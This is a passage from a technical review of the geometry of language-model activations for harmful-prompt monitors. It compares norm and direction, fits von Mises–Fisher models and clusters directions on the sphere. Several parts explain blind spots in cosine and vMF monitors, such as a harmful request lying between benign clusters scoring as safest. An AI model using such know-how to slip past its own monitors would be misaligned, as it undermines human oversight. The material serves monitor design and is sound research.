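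### Norm and the stability of steered text

The fullest comparison of norm and direction comes from work on steering, which pushes a model's output towards a concept by changing its activations as it runs. Some steering methods rotate activations without changing their norms, on the assumption that norm carries no information about the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this assumption in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used datasets for truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments).

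In one experiment, they rotated every activation at a layer three-quarters of the way through each model until its cosine with the concept's direction reached a chosen value, then multiplied it by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. At a cosine of 0.7, activations of the original length gave a perplexity on Wikipedia text 152 times that of the unsteered model. Multiplying them by 1.2 lowered this to 84 times, while multiplying them by 0.9 raised it to 263 times. The effect on the concept, such as how often the model wrote something positive, differed by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths.

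Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong steering at a fixed norm leaves too little room for everything else the activation represents. The geometry is consistent with this. If an activation at right angles to the concept's direction is rotated to a cosine of 0.7 with that direction, without changing its norm, its original content shrinks to $\sqrt{1-0.7^2}$, or 71%, of its former length. Multiplying the rotated activation by 1.2 raises this to 86%.

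The benefit is limited to strong steering, and a perplexity 84 times higher than normal still means that the model is badly broken. At a cosine of 0.1, where steering did little damage, the longer activations were very slightly worse than the originals. Norm therefore affects how well the model works under these interventions, but this is weak evidence about whether norms differ between harmful and harmless prompts.

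### Probes with and without the norm

Aparin and Gaintseva tested more directly whether the norm encodes a concept. For each model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the raw activations, another on the same activations scaled to unit length, and a third on the norm alone. The table gives the probes' accuracy on toxicity, where guessing would get about 50%. The last column gives the standard deviation of the norm at a prompt's last token, as a percentage of its mean, averaged over ten collections of text.

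| Model | Raw activation | Unit length | Norm only | Variation in norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 78.6% | 78.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.1% | 76.5% | 54.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.6% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 84.0% | 56.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% | 52.7% |
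| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 83.9% | 84.5% | 47.1% | 8.8% |

The other datasets gave similar results. On SST-2, for example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with raw activations, 92.4% at unit length and 53.4% with the norm alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, removing the norm never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy with the norm alone ranged from 45.2% to 57.9%. The highest figure was for truthfulness in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where raw activations reached only 70.1%, so the norm may carry a weak signal there.

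Gemma's norms varied more between prompts than those of the Llama and Qwen models, by 17% on biomedical questions and up to 88% on scientific papers, compared with at most 15% on any collection in the other models. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to Gemma's design, which also normalises the output of each block. Yet the norm was no better at identifying toxicity in Gemma than in the other models, so norms can vary widely between prompts without carrying information about the concept of interest.

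Vardhan and Teja ran the same three-way comparison on parts of speech in Pythia-410M and got less clear-cut results. In their main result, accuracy was 82.3% for the full activation, 81.6% for direction and 29.7% for norm, compared with 16.7% for guessing. But in their layer-by-layer results, the full activation averaged 91.6% and direction only 79.9%, a gap of almost 12 points. Some of that gap may come from how the probes were trained rather than from information lost by removing the norm. The entries of a unit-length vector are small, so a probe needs large weights to use them, and common training methods penalise large weights.

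Even if the toxicity result is correct, it has limits. A linear probe on the norm is a single threshold, so it would miss a pattern in which some toxic texts had unusually small norms and others unusually large ones. Accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on the few extreme prompts that determine the TPR at 1% FPR. None of the three probes received the unit-length activation and the norm as separate inputs, which would show whether the norm adds anything once direction is known.

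The larger limit is that toxicity differs from harm, and none of the four datasets contains harmful requests. CivilComments consists of online comments, and the toxic ones are typically rude or hateful. An insulting comment may not ask for anything, while a request for help stealing someone's identity can be polite.

### Measuring harmful prompts directly

Several studies show that harmful requests remain detectable without the norm. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) divides the last token's activation by its norm, then takes the cosine between the result and a learned direction for harm. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful prompts had cosines near zero up to about layer 8, then rose steadily to 0.4 or more in the late layers, while benign prompts stayed near zero on average. The pattern also appeared in Mistral, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. So direction carries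 a good deal of information about harm, though the norm could carry some of the same information.

Direct comparisons of norms are rare, and some results that seem relevant don't isolate norm. Llorente-Saguer labels one baseline "L2-norm" in the plots of *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, but its score is the Euclidean distance to the safe centroid, which depends on angle as well as length. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared benign prompts with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, in eight open models. They stacked the activations of many prompts into one array, broke it down into a few patterns, and trained a classifier on how strongly each prompt showed them. The array keeps the activations at their original lengths, so a classifier of this kind could be using length, direction or both.

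In an informal experiment on Pythia-1.4B, posted online by someone learning the field, safe prompts had longer activations (larger norms) than harmful ones until the final layers, while the cosine between the two groups stayed above 0.99 until layer 23. The author took this as a sign that refusal depends on magnitude. But the code averages activations over all tokens, including the first. If the first token's activation is as oversized in this model as in Pythia-410M, it would push the cosine close to 1 by itself, and it would make the average longer for shorter prompts. A difference in word count between the two sets could then produce the whole result, which is at most a preliminary observation about one small model.

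Using only the last token avoids that problem, but Llorente-Saguer found that AdvBench and Alpaca prompts differ in their final punctuation. Without a chat template, the test would compare the norms of full stops in AdvBench with those of words in Alpaca. This could matter a lot, because massive activations sometimes occur at punctuation as well as at the first token. A fair test would remove the final punctuation or use a chat template, match the prompts for length and format, and report the norms of harmful and harmless prompts at each layer.

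### Whether a monitor can drop the norm

How much is at stake depends on how much norms vary. The squared distance between an activation of norm $r$ and a centroid of norm $R$, at an angle $\theta$, can be split into two parts:

$$(r-R)^2 + 2rR\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

The first part comes from the difference in length, and the second disappears when the angle is zero. If the angle is 20° and the two norms are about equal on average, the second part is about $0.12R^2$. If norms typically differ from $R$ by 8%, as in most of the Llama and Qwen models, the first part is about $0.006R^2$, a twentieth of the second, so a Euclidean monitor on the last token would mostly measure the angle. In Gemma, where norms typically differ from $R$ by 53%, the first part is about $0.28R^2$, more than twice the second, so the distance would mostly reflect length.

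If norm carries as little information about harm as it does about toxicity, that extra variation in Gemma is noise, and a Euclidean monitor would do better without it. If harmful prompts do have unusual norms, a cosine monitor would discard a useful signal, and the loss would be greatest in Gemma. In the other models, dropping the norm should make little difference for typical prompts, though it could matter for a rare prompt with an extreme norm.

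## What does a von Mises–Fisher model assume, and how is it fitted?

If a monitor discards the norm, each activation is a point on the unit sphere, and benign prompts can be modelled as a distribution over that sphere. The standard choice is the von Mises–Fisher distribution (vMF), which is bell-shaped and has one centre and one number for its width. It assumes that benign prompts scatter evenly around a mean direction, which a cosine monitor assumes implicitly. It also gives a linear formula for comparing two classes of prompts.

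### The density and its two parameters

For a unit vector $u$ with $d$ entries, the density is

$$f(u) = C_d(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot u}, \qquad \frac{1}{C_d(\kappa)} = I_{d/2-1}(\kappa)\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,\kappa^{1-d/2}.$$

The mean direction $\mu$ is itself a unit vector, so $\mu\cdot u$ is the cosine of the angle between $\mu$ and $u$. The concentration $\kappa$ sets how quickly the density falls as that cosine drops. With $\kappa = 10$, lowering the cosine by 0.1 divides the density by $e$, about 2.7. With $\kappa = 0$, all directions are equally likely.

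The normalising constant $C_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. It contains a modified Bessel function, $I$, which has no simple formula, but standard software can compute it. In high dimensions the software has to work with logarithms, because a number like $e^{960}$ is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic.

The spread implied by a given $\kappa$ depends on the dimension. Kulkarni (2026) explains in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* that a highly concentrated vMF on a circle is approximately a normal distribution of angles with variance $1/\kappa$. A $\kappa$ of 960 therefore gives a standard deviation of about 1.8° on a circle. In 1,024 dimensions, with the same $\kappa$, a typical direction is 53° from the mean.

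Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, brought the vMF into machine learning as a model for text documents and gene measurements. They point out that it has the maximum entropy of any distribution on the sphere with a given average, which means it assumes the least beyond that average.

### A round Gaussian on the sphere

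The vMF is what remains of a round Gaussian, one with the same variance along every axis, when we keep only the points at distance 1 from the origin. *Spherical Regression under Mismatch Corruption with Application to Automated Knowledge Translation* (2018) states the exact correspondence. Take a Gaussian centred on the unit vector $\mu$ with variance $1/\kappa$ along each axis. Its density is proportional to

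$$e^{-\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2} = e^{-\frac{\kappa}{2}\left(\lVert x\rVert^2 + 1 - 2\mu\cdot x\right)}.$$

On the sphere, $\lVert x\rVert^2 = 1$, so the first two terms in the bracket are constant and only $e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot x}$ varies, which gives the vMF density. If the centre has norm $M$ and the variance is $\sigma^2$, the same steps give $\kappa = M/\sigma^2$.

A round Gaussian may be a poor model of real activations, though, because its norm is nearly constant in high dimensions. Dryden (2005), in *Statistical analysis on high-dimensional spheres and shape spaces*, gives the variance of the squared norm as $2/d$ for a Gaussian centred on the origin with variance $1/d$ per axis. The standard deviation of the norm is then about $1/\sqrt{2d}$ of its mean, and moving the centre away from the origin lowers this fraction. For the 2,048 entries of a Llama-3.2-1B activation, the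 norm should therefore vary by at most about 1.6%, but Aparin and Gaintseva measured 6%. The directions could still follow a vMF if the norms vary for a separate reason.

### Fitting the mean direction and the concentration

To fit a vMF to benign prompts, we divide each activation by its norm and average the resulting unit vectors. The average's direction estimates $\mu$, and its length $R$ determines $\kappa$. For example, the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), which points at 45° and has length 0.71. Vectors that all point the same way give $R = 1$. Two opposite vectors cancel, so $R = 0$ and the mean direction is undefined.

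Both estimates come from maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Write $\hat\mu$ for the direction of the average. The log-likelihood of $n$ prompts is

$$n\left[\log C_d(\kappa) + \kappa R\,(\mu\cdot\hat\mu)\right],$$

which is largest when $\mu = \hat\mu$, whatever the concentration. Setting the derivative with respect to $\kappa$ to zero then gives

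$$\frac{I_{d/2}(\kappa)}{I_{d/2-1}(\kappa)} = R.$$

The left-hand side is the length of the average vector under a vMF with concentration $\kappa$, so fitting sets $\kappa$ so that this length matches that of the observed average.

No formula solves this equation exactly. Banerjee and colleagues wrote the ratio of Bessel functions as a continued fraction and cut it short, which gives $1/R \approx d/\kappa + R$, or $\kappa \approx dR/(1-R^2)$. They then found by experiment that a small correction improved the result:

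$$\kappa \approx \frac{R\,(d - R^2)}{1 - R^2}.$$

With $d = 1{,}024$ and $R = 0.6$, the formula gives 0.6 × 1,023.64 / 0.64, or about 960. In one of their tests, with 1,000 dimensions and a true $\kappa$ of 800, it gave 800.13, while two older approximations gave 1,121 and 777. *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* (Sra, 2016) describes how two steps of Newton's method can refine the estimate.

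Small samples cause more error than the formula. If the true mean vector has length $\rho$, the squared length of an average of $n$ unit vectors is about $\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)/n$, which exceeds $\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.6$ in 1,024 dimensions, ten prompts would typically give $R = 0.65$ and a $\kappa$ of about 1,160, which is 20% too high. The estimated mean direction would typically be off by 23°. With 100 prompts, the errors shrink to about 2% and 8°.

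A high $\kappa$ is also weak evidence that benign prompts have much in common, because a large shared mean can produce one by itself. In the simplified picture of a shared mean with $k = 0.3$, benign and harmful prompts both give an $R$ of 0.96 and a $\kappa$ of about 11,900 in 1,024 dimensions, even though the prompts have nothing else in common.

### Random directions are almost at right angles

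Distances on a high-dimensional sphere behave unlike those on a globe. Take a direction $u$ drawn uniformly at random. Its squared entries add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so

$$u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_d^2 = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{average of } u_1^2 = \frac{1}{d}.$$

The average of $u_1$ itself is zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely. The standard deviation of $u_1$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$. Because we can rotate the axes so that the first one lies along any fixed direction, the projection onto that direction has the same standard deviation.

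In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/32, or about 0.031. Its distribution is close to normal, an approximation that Mudarisov and colleagues use in their model of the residual stream. About 95% of random directions therefore lie between 86.5° and 93.5° from a given direction. *DANCo* (2012) proves the limiting case, in which the dimension is infinite and any two random directions are at right angles.

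The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which puts a cosine of 0.6 at 19 standard deviations from zero. This comparison is wrong for activations with a large shared mean, because even unrelated prompts don't point in random directions.

### Typical prompts form a ring

The vMF density is highest at the mean direction, yet in high dimensions almost no prompts lie near it, because so little of the sphere's surface area is there. On a globe, the circle of points at angle $\theta$ from the north pole has a circumference proportional to $\sin\theta$, which is zero at the pole. *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds* (2024) gives the density of the angle from the mean direction in the three-dimensional case, which Ronald Fisher studied in 1953. It is proportional to $e^{\kappa\cos\theta}\sin\theta$, so even in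 three dimensions the most likely angle is greater than zero.

In $d$ dimensions the shortage of room near the pole is far more severe. If $t$ is the cosine between a prompt and the mean direction, its density is proportional to

$$e^{\kappa t}\,(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}.$$

The first factor comes from the vMF density, and the second measures how much of the sphere's surface lies at that cosine. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) integrates this product to obtain the normalising constant. In the example with $d = 1{,}024$ and $\kappa = 960$, raising the cosine from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the first factor by $e^{288}$ but divides the second by $e^{620}$. The product peaks at a cosine of about 0.6, which is also the value of $R$.

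The spread around that peak follows from the fitting formula. Aboussalah (2026), in *The Curved Exponential Family of Cylindrical Distributions*, gives the variance of the cosine as the rate at which $R$ rises with $\kappa$. Differentiating $\kappa \approx dR/(1-R^2)$ and inverting the result gives a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1-R^2}{\sqrt{d\,(1+R^2)}} = \frac{0.64}{\sqrt{1{,}024 \times 1.36}} \approx 0.017.$$

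With $R = 0$ the formula reduces to $1/\sqrt{d}$, as it should. (The exact variance, $1 - R^2 - (d-1)R/\kappa$, is awkward to use by hand because it subtracts nearly equal numbers. With $R = 0.6$, a $\kappa$ of 959.5 gives a spread of 0.017, but rounding it to 960 gives 0.025.)

Nearly all prompts from this vMF therefore have cosines between 0.55 and 0.65, so they lie in a thin ring 49° to 57° from the mean direction. Two prompts picked at random are about 69° apart, farther than either is from the mean. An activation exactly along the mean direction would have the highest density on the sphere, but it would be unlike any prompt in the data because its cosine would be 23 standard deviations from the typical value.

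### With one class, the vMF score is a cosine

A one-class monitor could use the vMF density as its safety score and flag prompts with a low value. The logarithm of the density is

$$\log f(u) = \log C_d(\kappa) + \kappa\,\mu\cdot u.$$

The first term is the same for every prompt, and $\kappa$ is positive, so the score increases with the cosine to $\mu$. The vMF monitor and the cosine monitor therefore rank all prompts in the same order and have the same AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR. Even a badly estimated $\kappa$ would change neither figure. Both monitors give the safest possible score to an activation exactly at the mean direction, although no benign prompt produces an activation like it.

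In practice, the two methods may differ slightly because the vMF takes its mean direction from unit vectors, while a cosine monitor may use the centroid of the raw activations, which gives longer activations more weight. Their rankings match only if both averages point the same way.

### With two classes, the vMF rule is linear

If harmful examples are available too, we can fit one vMF to each class and ask which makes a new prompt more likely. Let the benign class have mean direction $\mu_b$ and concentration $\kappa_b$, and the harmful class $\mu_h$ and $\kappa_h$. Subtracting the two log densities gives the log-likelihood ratio:

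$$\log\frac{f_h(u)}{f_b(u)} = (\kappa_h\mu_h - \kappa_b\mu_b)\cdot u + \log\frac{C_d(\kappa_h)}{C_d(\kappa_b)}.$$

This is a projection of $u$ onto a fixed vector, plus a constant, so it is linear in $u$ even when the concentrations differ. A two-class vMF monitor is therefore a linear monitor on normalised activations.

When the concentrations are equal, the constant disappears and the rule picks the class whose mean direction is nearer in angle. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) note in *MARVEL* that most earlier vMF classifiers took this form. They considered its boundaries too rigid for medical images, so they built a non-linear version. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) instead gives each class of images its own concentration, which keeps the comparison between any two classes linear.

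Unequal concentrations do change the verdicts. Suppose the benign class has $R = 0.6$ and the harmful class is more scattered, with $R = 0.5$. In 1,024 dimensions the concentrations are about 960 and 683, and the log-likelihood ratio is roughly

$$683\cos\theta_h - 960\cos\theta_b + 153,$$

where $\theta_h$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles from the prompt to the two mean directions. A prompt with a cosine of 0.5 to both means scores about 15, so the rule calls it harmful. One with a cosine of 0.6 to both scores about −13, which makes it benign. Neither prompt is nearer to one mean than to the other, but a cosine of 0.5 is typical of the looser harmful class and a cosine of 0.6 is typical of the tighter benign one. (Taken literally, a score of 15 means odds of about three million to one, which nobody should believe.)

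If $\bar u$ is the average of a class's unit vectors, the approximation for $\kappa$ gives $\kappa\mu \approx d\,\bar u/(1-R^2)$. When both classes have the same $R$, the vector $\kappa_h\mu_h - \kappa_b\mu_b$ therefore points along $\bar u_h - \bar u_b$, the difference of the class means after normalisation. A linear monitor trained on normalised activations, for example by logistic regression, can represent every rule that a pair of vMFs can. The vMF uses only the two class averages, so it loses information about how the entries vary together but has less to estimate.

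If we write the rule's fixed vector as $w$ and its constant as $c$, and substitute $u = x/\lVert x\rVert$, the boundary in the original activations is $w\cdot x + c\,\lVert x\rVert = 0$. This is a cone with its tip at the origin, so a linear monitor on raw activations can reproduce it only when $c = 0$, which flattens the cone into a plane.

### Why Gaussian boundaries curve

Two Gaussians generally don't give a linear rule. With covariances $\Sigma_b$ and $\Sigma_h$, their log-likelihood ratio contains the term

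$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}\left(\Sigma_b^{-1} - \Sigma_h^{-1}\right)x,$$

which involves squares and products of the entries. It vanishes if the covariances are equal. Otherwise the boundary curves. In one dimension, suppose that both classes are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for benign prompts and 2 for harmful ones. The harmful class is then more likely beyond 1.36 on either side, and no single threshold can separate the classes in this way.

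For round Gaussians with unequal variances, the squared term is a constant times $\lVert x\rVert^2$. On the unit sphere, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is always 1, so the term is the same for every prompt. That is why the boundary between two vMFs is linear even when their concentrations differ. Normalising removes the curvature caused by a difference in overall spread, but not the curvature caused by the classes spreading along different axes, a difference the vMF cannot describe.

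### Equal spread in every direction

The main restriction of the vMF is that it spreads equally in every direction around the mean. Banerjee and colleagues describe its lines of equal density as circles. The average of the unit vectors determines the rest of the distribution. In the example with $R = 0.6$ and 1,024 dimensions, the model implies a standard deviation of 0.025 along each of the 1,023 axes perpendicular to $\mu$.

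Suppose instead that benign prompts have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one of these axes and 0.01 along another. A prompt 0.1 from the mean is then one standard deviation away if it differs along the first axis, but ten if it differs along the second. A vMF monitor gives both prompts the same score if their cosines with the mean direction are equal. It could therefore miss a harmful prompt that differs from benign ones along an axis where benign prompts vary little.

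Aboussalah describes a test of this assumption, which compares the spread in the data with the spread that the fitted vMF implies. The test rejected the vMF on hourly buoy records of wave direction. A more flexible distribution gave unseen observations about 1.6 times the density that the vMF did, on average. This shows that the assumption can fail in real data, but because wave directions lie on a circle, it doesn't show how badly the assumption fails for activations.

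The projected normal distribution relaxes the restriction by starting from a Gaussian with any mean and covariance, then dividing each draw by its norm. This is close to what a monitor does when it normalises activations. If the Gaussian is round, the result is nearly a vMF. In the example, the cosines would have a spread of 0.018 instead of 0.017. If the Gaussian is stretched, the directions spread more along some axes than others and can have more than one peak. The projected normal's density is complicated, so as a shortcut Mudarisov and colleagues computed the mean and covariance of the unit vectors, drew samples from a Gaussian with those values and normalised the samples.

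The Kent distribution adds a squared term to the exponent of the vMF. In Sra's notation, its density is proportional to

$$e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot u \,+\, u^{\top}\!A\,u}, \qquad A\mu = 0,$$

where the matrix $A$ sets the extra spread along each axis. On an ordinary sphere, the circles of equal density become ovals. Without the condition $A\mu = 0$, this is the more general Fisher–Bingham distribution, which is what remains of a Gaussian with any covariance when we restrict it to the sphere. If two classes have different matrices, the squared terms no longer cancel and the boundary between them curves.

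This flexibility requires many more parameters. In 1,024 dimensions, a vMF has 1,024 free parameters, while a projected normal or Kent distribution has more than half a million. AdvBench, by comparison, has 520 prompts. Banerjee and colleagues warn that these more flexible models need far more data, and that the Kent distribution can be difficult to fit in more than three dimensions. One compromise is to let the spread differ along only a few axes, such as those along which benign activations vary most, and keep it equal along the rest.

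## Do activations form one cluster on the sphere, or several?

A single vMF distribution has one peak, but benign prompts range from recipes to code, and their activations may cluster around several directions. Suppose half of them point 40° to one side of the mean direction and half point 40° to the other. A monitor that scores each prompt by its cosine with the mean gives them all 0.77. A harmful request halfway between the two groups gets 1, the safest possible score, even though no benign prompt is near it. A monitor that measured the angle to the nearest group would place the request 40° away.

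On ordinary text, a single von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution fits activations worse than more flexible distributions, though this doesn't prove that there are separate clusters. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for harmful requests.

### Spherical k-means

The simplest way to look for clusters of directions is spherical k-means, which *FlashHead* (2026) credits to Dhillon and Modha (2001). It sorts directions into a chosen number of clusters, $k$:

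1. Divide each activation by its norm and pick $k$ starting centres, for example $k$ of the directions at random.
2. Assign each direction to the centre with which it has the highest cosine.
3. Average the directions in each cluster and rescale the average to length 1, which gives the new centre.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no direction changes cluster.

Because all the vectors have norm 1, the centre nearest in angle is also nearest in straight-line distance. As *Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms* (2025) explains, the method is ordinary k-means with the centres kept on the sphere. Without the rescaling in step 3, a scattered cluster would have a shorter centre than a tight one, and length would affect the assignments again.

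Suppose five directions lie on a circle at 0°, 10°, 50°, 90° and 100°, and the centres start at 0° and 10°. Only the direction at 0° is closest to the first centre, so the second centre moves to 64°, the mean direction of the other four. The direction at 10° is now closer to the first centre and switches. The centres then move to 5° and 80° and stay there, which gives the clusters {0°, 10°} and {50°, 90°, 100°}. If the centres start at 90° and 100° instead, the clusters are {0°, 10°, 50°} and {90°, 100°}. Both results fit equally well here, but in general some starts lead to worse clusters, so researchers usually try several and keep the best result.

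The computation needed for clustering is rarely an obstacle. *FlashHead* sorted the 128,256 token embeddings of a Llama-3.2 model into 8,016 clusters in four hours on one graphics processor. Very short vectors are a bigger problem, because a small change can greatly alter their direction. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) clustered training examples by the activity of features inside a model, and excluded the 5% with the shortest vectors before normalising the rest. Raw activations are seldom that short, but a prompt's activation can become that short after centring if it was close to the mean.

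### Soft assignment with a vMF mixture

Spherical k-means puts the direction at 50° wholly in one cluster, although it is equally close to both groups. A vMF mixture can split it. The density is a weighted sum of $K$ vMFs, each with its own mean direction and concentration:

$$p(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, C_d(\kappa_k)\, e^{\kappa_k\,\mu_k\cdot u},$$

where the weights $\pi_k$ add up to 1. The usual fitting method is expectation–maximisation (EM), which Banerjee and colleagues worked out for vMFs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, set out its two alternating steps. The first computes each cluster's responsibility for each direction, which is the probability that the direction came from that cluster:

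$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\, C_d(\kappa_k)\, e^{\kappa_k\,\mu_k\cdot u_i}}{\sum_j \pi_j\, C_d(\kappa_j)\, e^{\kappa_j\,\mu_j\cdot u_i}}.$$

The second step refits each cluster, counting each direction in proportion to its responsibility. The new weight $\pi_k$ is the average responsibility, and the new mean direction is the direction of $\sum_i \gamma_{ik}u_i$. The new concentration is computed from the length of the weighted average, using the same formula as for a single vMF.

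Suppose two clusters have equal weights and concentrations, and a direction has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with their means. If $\kappa = 10$, the responsibilities are 73% and 27%. If $\kappa = 960$, as in the 1,024-dimensional example of the last section, the odds are $e^{96}$ to one in favor of the first cluster. At that concentration, a difference of only 0.01 between the cosines gives odds of about 15,000 to one. Typical activations have thousands of dimensions, so soft assignment is almost the same as hard assignment, and spherical k-means is a reasonable shortcut. EM still has the advantage of letting clusters differ in weight and concentration.

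Yu and colleagues fitted such a mixture to the embeddings of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one space. They argue that a single Gaussian treats rare but valid content as abnormal because that content lies far from the centre. A safety monitor that represents all harmless requests with a single centre could make the same mistake with unusual ones. However, CLIP's training compares vectors by cosine similarity, so its directions may be better organised than a language model's.

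A mixture also changes the shape of a monitor's boundary. With one vMF distribution per class, the rule is linear on normalised activations. With several per class, the score depends mostly on the best-matching cluster in each class, and the boundary is made of joined flat pieces.

Neither method finds the number of clusters by itself, and both will return ten clusters from a single smooth cloud if we ask for ten. Adding clusters can only improve the best possible fit to the training data, and one cluster per prompt fits it perfectly, so researchers have to compare the options on held-out data. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) applied ordinary k-means to the last-token activations of instruction prompts in Gemma-2-9B, and people could recognise themes in the resulting groups. But when the clusters were used to steer models, the results had no consistent relation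 to the number of clusters. Recognisable themes are therefore weak evidence that a particular number of clusters is right.

### Five shapes for ordinary text

Mudarisov and colleagues made the most direct comparison of one cluster with several. For each of their six base models, they took the last token's activation after the final layer on 1,024 web passages and fitted five families of distributions to the directions of those activations.

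| Family | What it assumes | What held-out data decided |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sphere | All directions are equally likely | Nothing |
| Cap | All directions within some angle of the mean are equally likely | The angle |
| Single vMF | One round peak | Nothing |
| vMF mixture | Several round peaks, all equally tight | The number of peaks, up to 64 |
| Projected normal | A normalised Gaussian with extra spread along a few axes | The number of axes, up to 512 |

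They used about 60% of the source documents for fitting, 20% for choosing the settings and 20% for the final test. To choose the settings, they drew artificial activations from each fitted distribution and compared them with real ones on pairwise cosines, pairwise distances, nearest-neighbour distances and cosines with the overall mean direction. Every family had the same distribution of norms, so the families could differ only in their directions.

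The final test used activations from earlier layers, which were not used in the fitting. At each layer, Mudarisov and colleagues took a passage's activation and measured what share of other passages' final activations were closer to it in angle than the passage's own final activation was. They then replaced the other passages' activations with 256 artificial ones from each family and checked how much the share changed. A family does well if it assigns the right amount of probability to the regions that the model's activations pass through. The table gives the average error on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so 0.3 means that the share was typically wrong by a factor of about 2, and 1 means a factor of 10. The first row is a reference that uses real final activations from other documents. Bold marks the best of the fitted families for each model.

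| Source of the activations | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sample | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Uniform sphere | 0.537 | 1.910 | 0.138 | 0.160 | 1.278 | 1.657 |
| Cap | 0.379 | 0.266 | 0.150 | 0.080 | 0.365 | 0.573 |
| Single vMF | 0.329 | 0.348 | 0.156 | 0.077 | 0.429 | 0.642 |
| vMF mixture | 0.086 | **0.102** | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.195 | 0.186 |
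| Projected normal | **0.033** | 0.103 | **0.107** | **0.022** | **0.117** | **0.139** |

The projected normal had the lowest error in five of the six models, and the vMF mixture had the lowest in the other. Both beat the single vMF in all six. In Qwen2.5-7B, the single vMF was typically wrong by a factor of 4.4, compared with 1.5 for the mixture and 1.4 for the projected normal. In Llama-3-8B the differences were small, and the single vMF did slightly worse than assuming no preferred direction. When Mudarisov and colleagues resampled the test documents, the projected normal was reliably better than the mixture in Gemma-2B and the two Qwen models, but they could not tell which was better in the other three.

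The results count more clearly against a round peak than against a single peak. A single vMF can fail because the activations have several peaks or because they have one peak that isn't round. A mixture would improve the fit in both cases, since several round clusters can cover a single stretched cloud, much as a row of circles can cover an oval. The projected normal, which is often a single stretched cloud, did at least as well as the mixture almost everywhere.

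The mixture was also at a disadvantage because Mudarisov and colleagues fitted it by spherical k-means and gave all its clusters the same concentration, so it could not represent a tight cluster next to a loose one. In several models the fit was still improving at 64 clusters, the most they tried. They had about 600 passages for fitting, which gives fewer than ten per cluster when there are 64. In the last section's example, the mean direction estimated from ten prompts was off by 23°. A larger sample might favour the mixture more.

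The advantage of the flexible shapes also mostly disappeared when Mudarisov and colleagues repeated the test with Euclidean distance. No family was consistently best, and in Gemma-7B the single vMF had an error of 0.299, compared with 0.414 for the mixture. All five families assume that norms and directions are independent. If they are not, a better model of direction can still predict distances badly.

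These findings all concern ordinary web text at the last layer, just before the model predicts the next token. Mudarisov and colleagues found that final activations were more similar among passages with the same most likely next token than among other passages, so some of the structure may reflect the next word more than the subject. In a chat model, requests that the model is about to refuse could group together because many refusals open with the same words. Monitors usually read middle layers, where the shape may be different.

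### One vMF per class in Steer-to-Detect

*Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026), which distinguishes human-written from machine-written text, instead assumes one vMF distribution per class, with the same concentration for both. It runs a text through a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, adding a learned vector at an intermediate layer to push the two classes apart. It then averages the activations of the last quarter of the tokens over the last eight layers and normalises the result. Because the concentrations are equal, the score is a projection onto the difference between the two mean directions.

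They support this with three observations. The norms of the averaged activations vary little in GPT-J-6B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Within each class, a histogram of the cosines with the mean direction has one peak. The estimated concentration is similar for human and machine text, and across scientific abstracts, news summaries, stories and reviews.

The first observation supports dropping the norm, but it doesn't show how many clusters there are. The second is weaker evidence than it seems, because the histogram can have one peak even when there are two clusters. This happens in the example that opened this section, where both groups of benign prompts have a cosine of 0.77 with the overall mean. Liang and Li also examined the kinds of writing separately, which would hide any clusters that correspond to them, whereas a monitor on a public service receives all kinds together.

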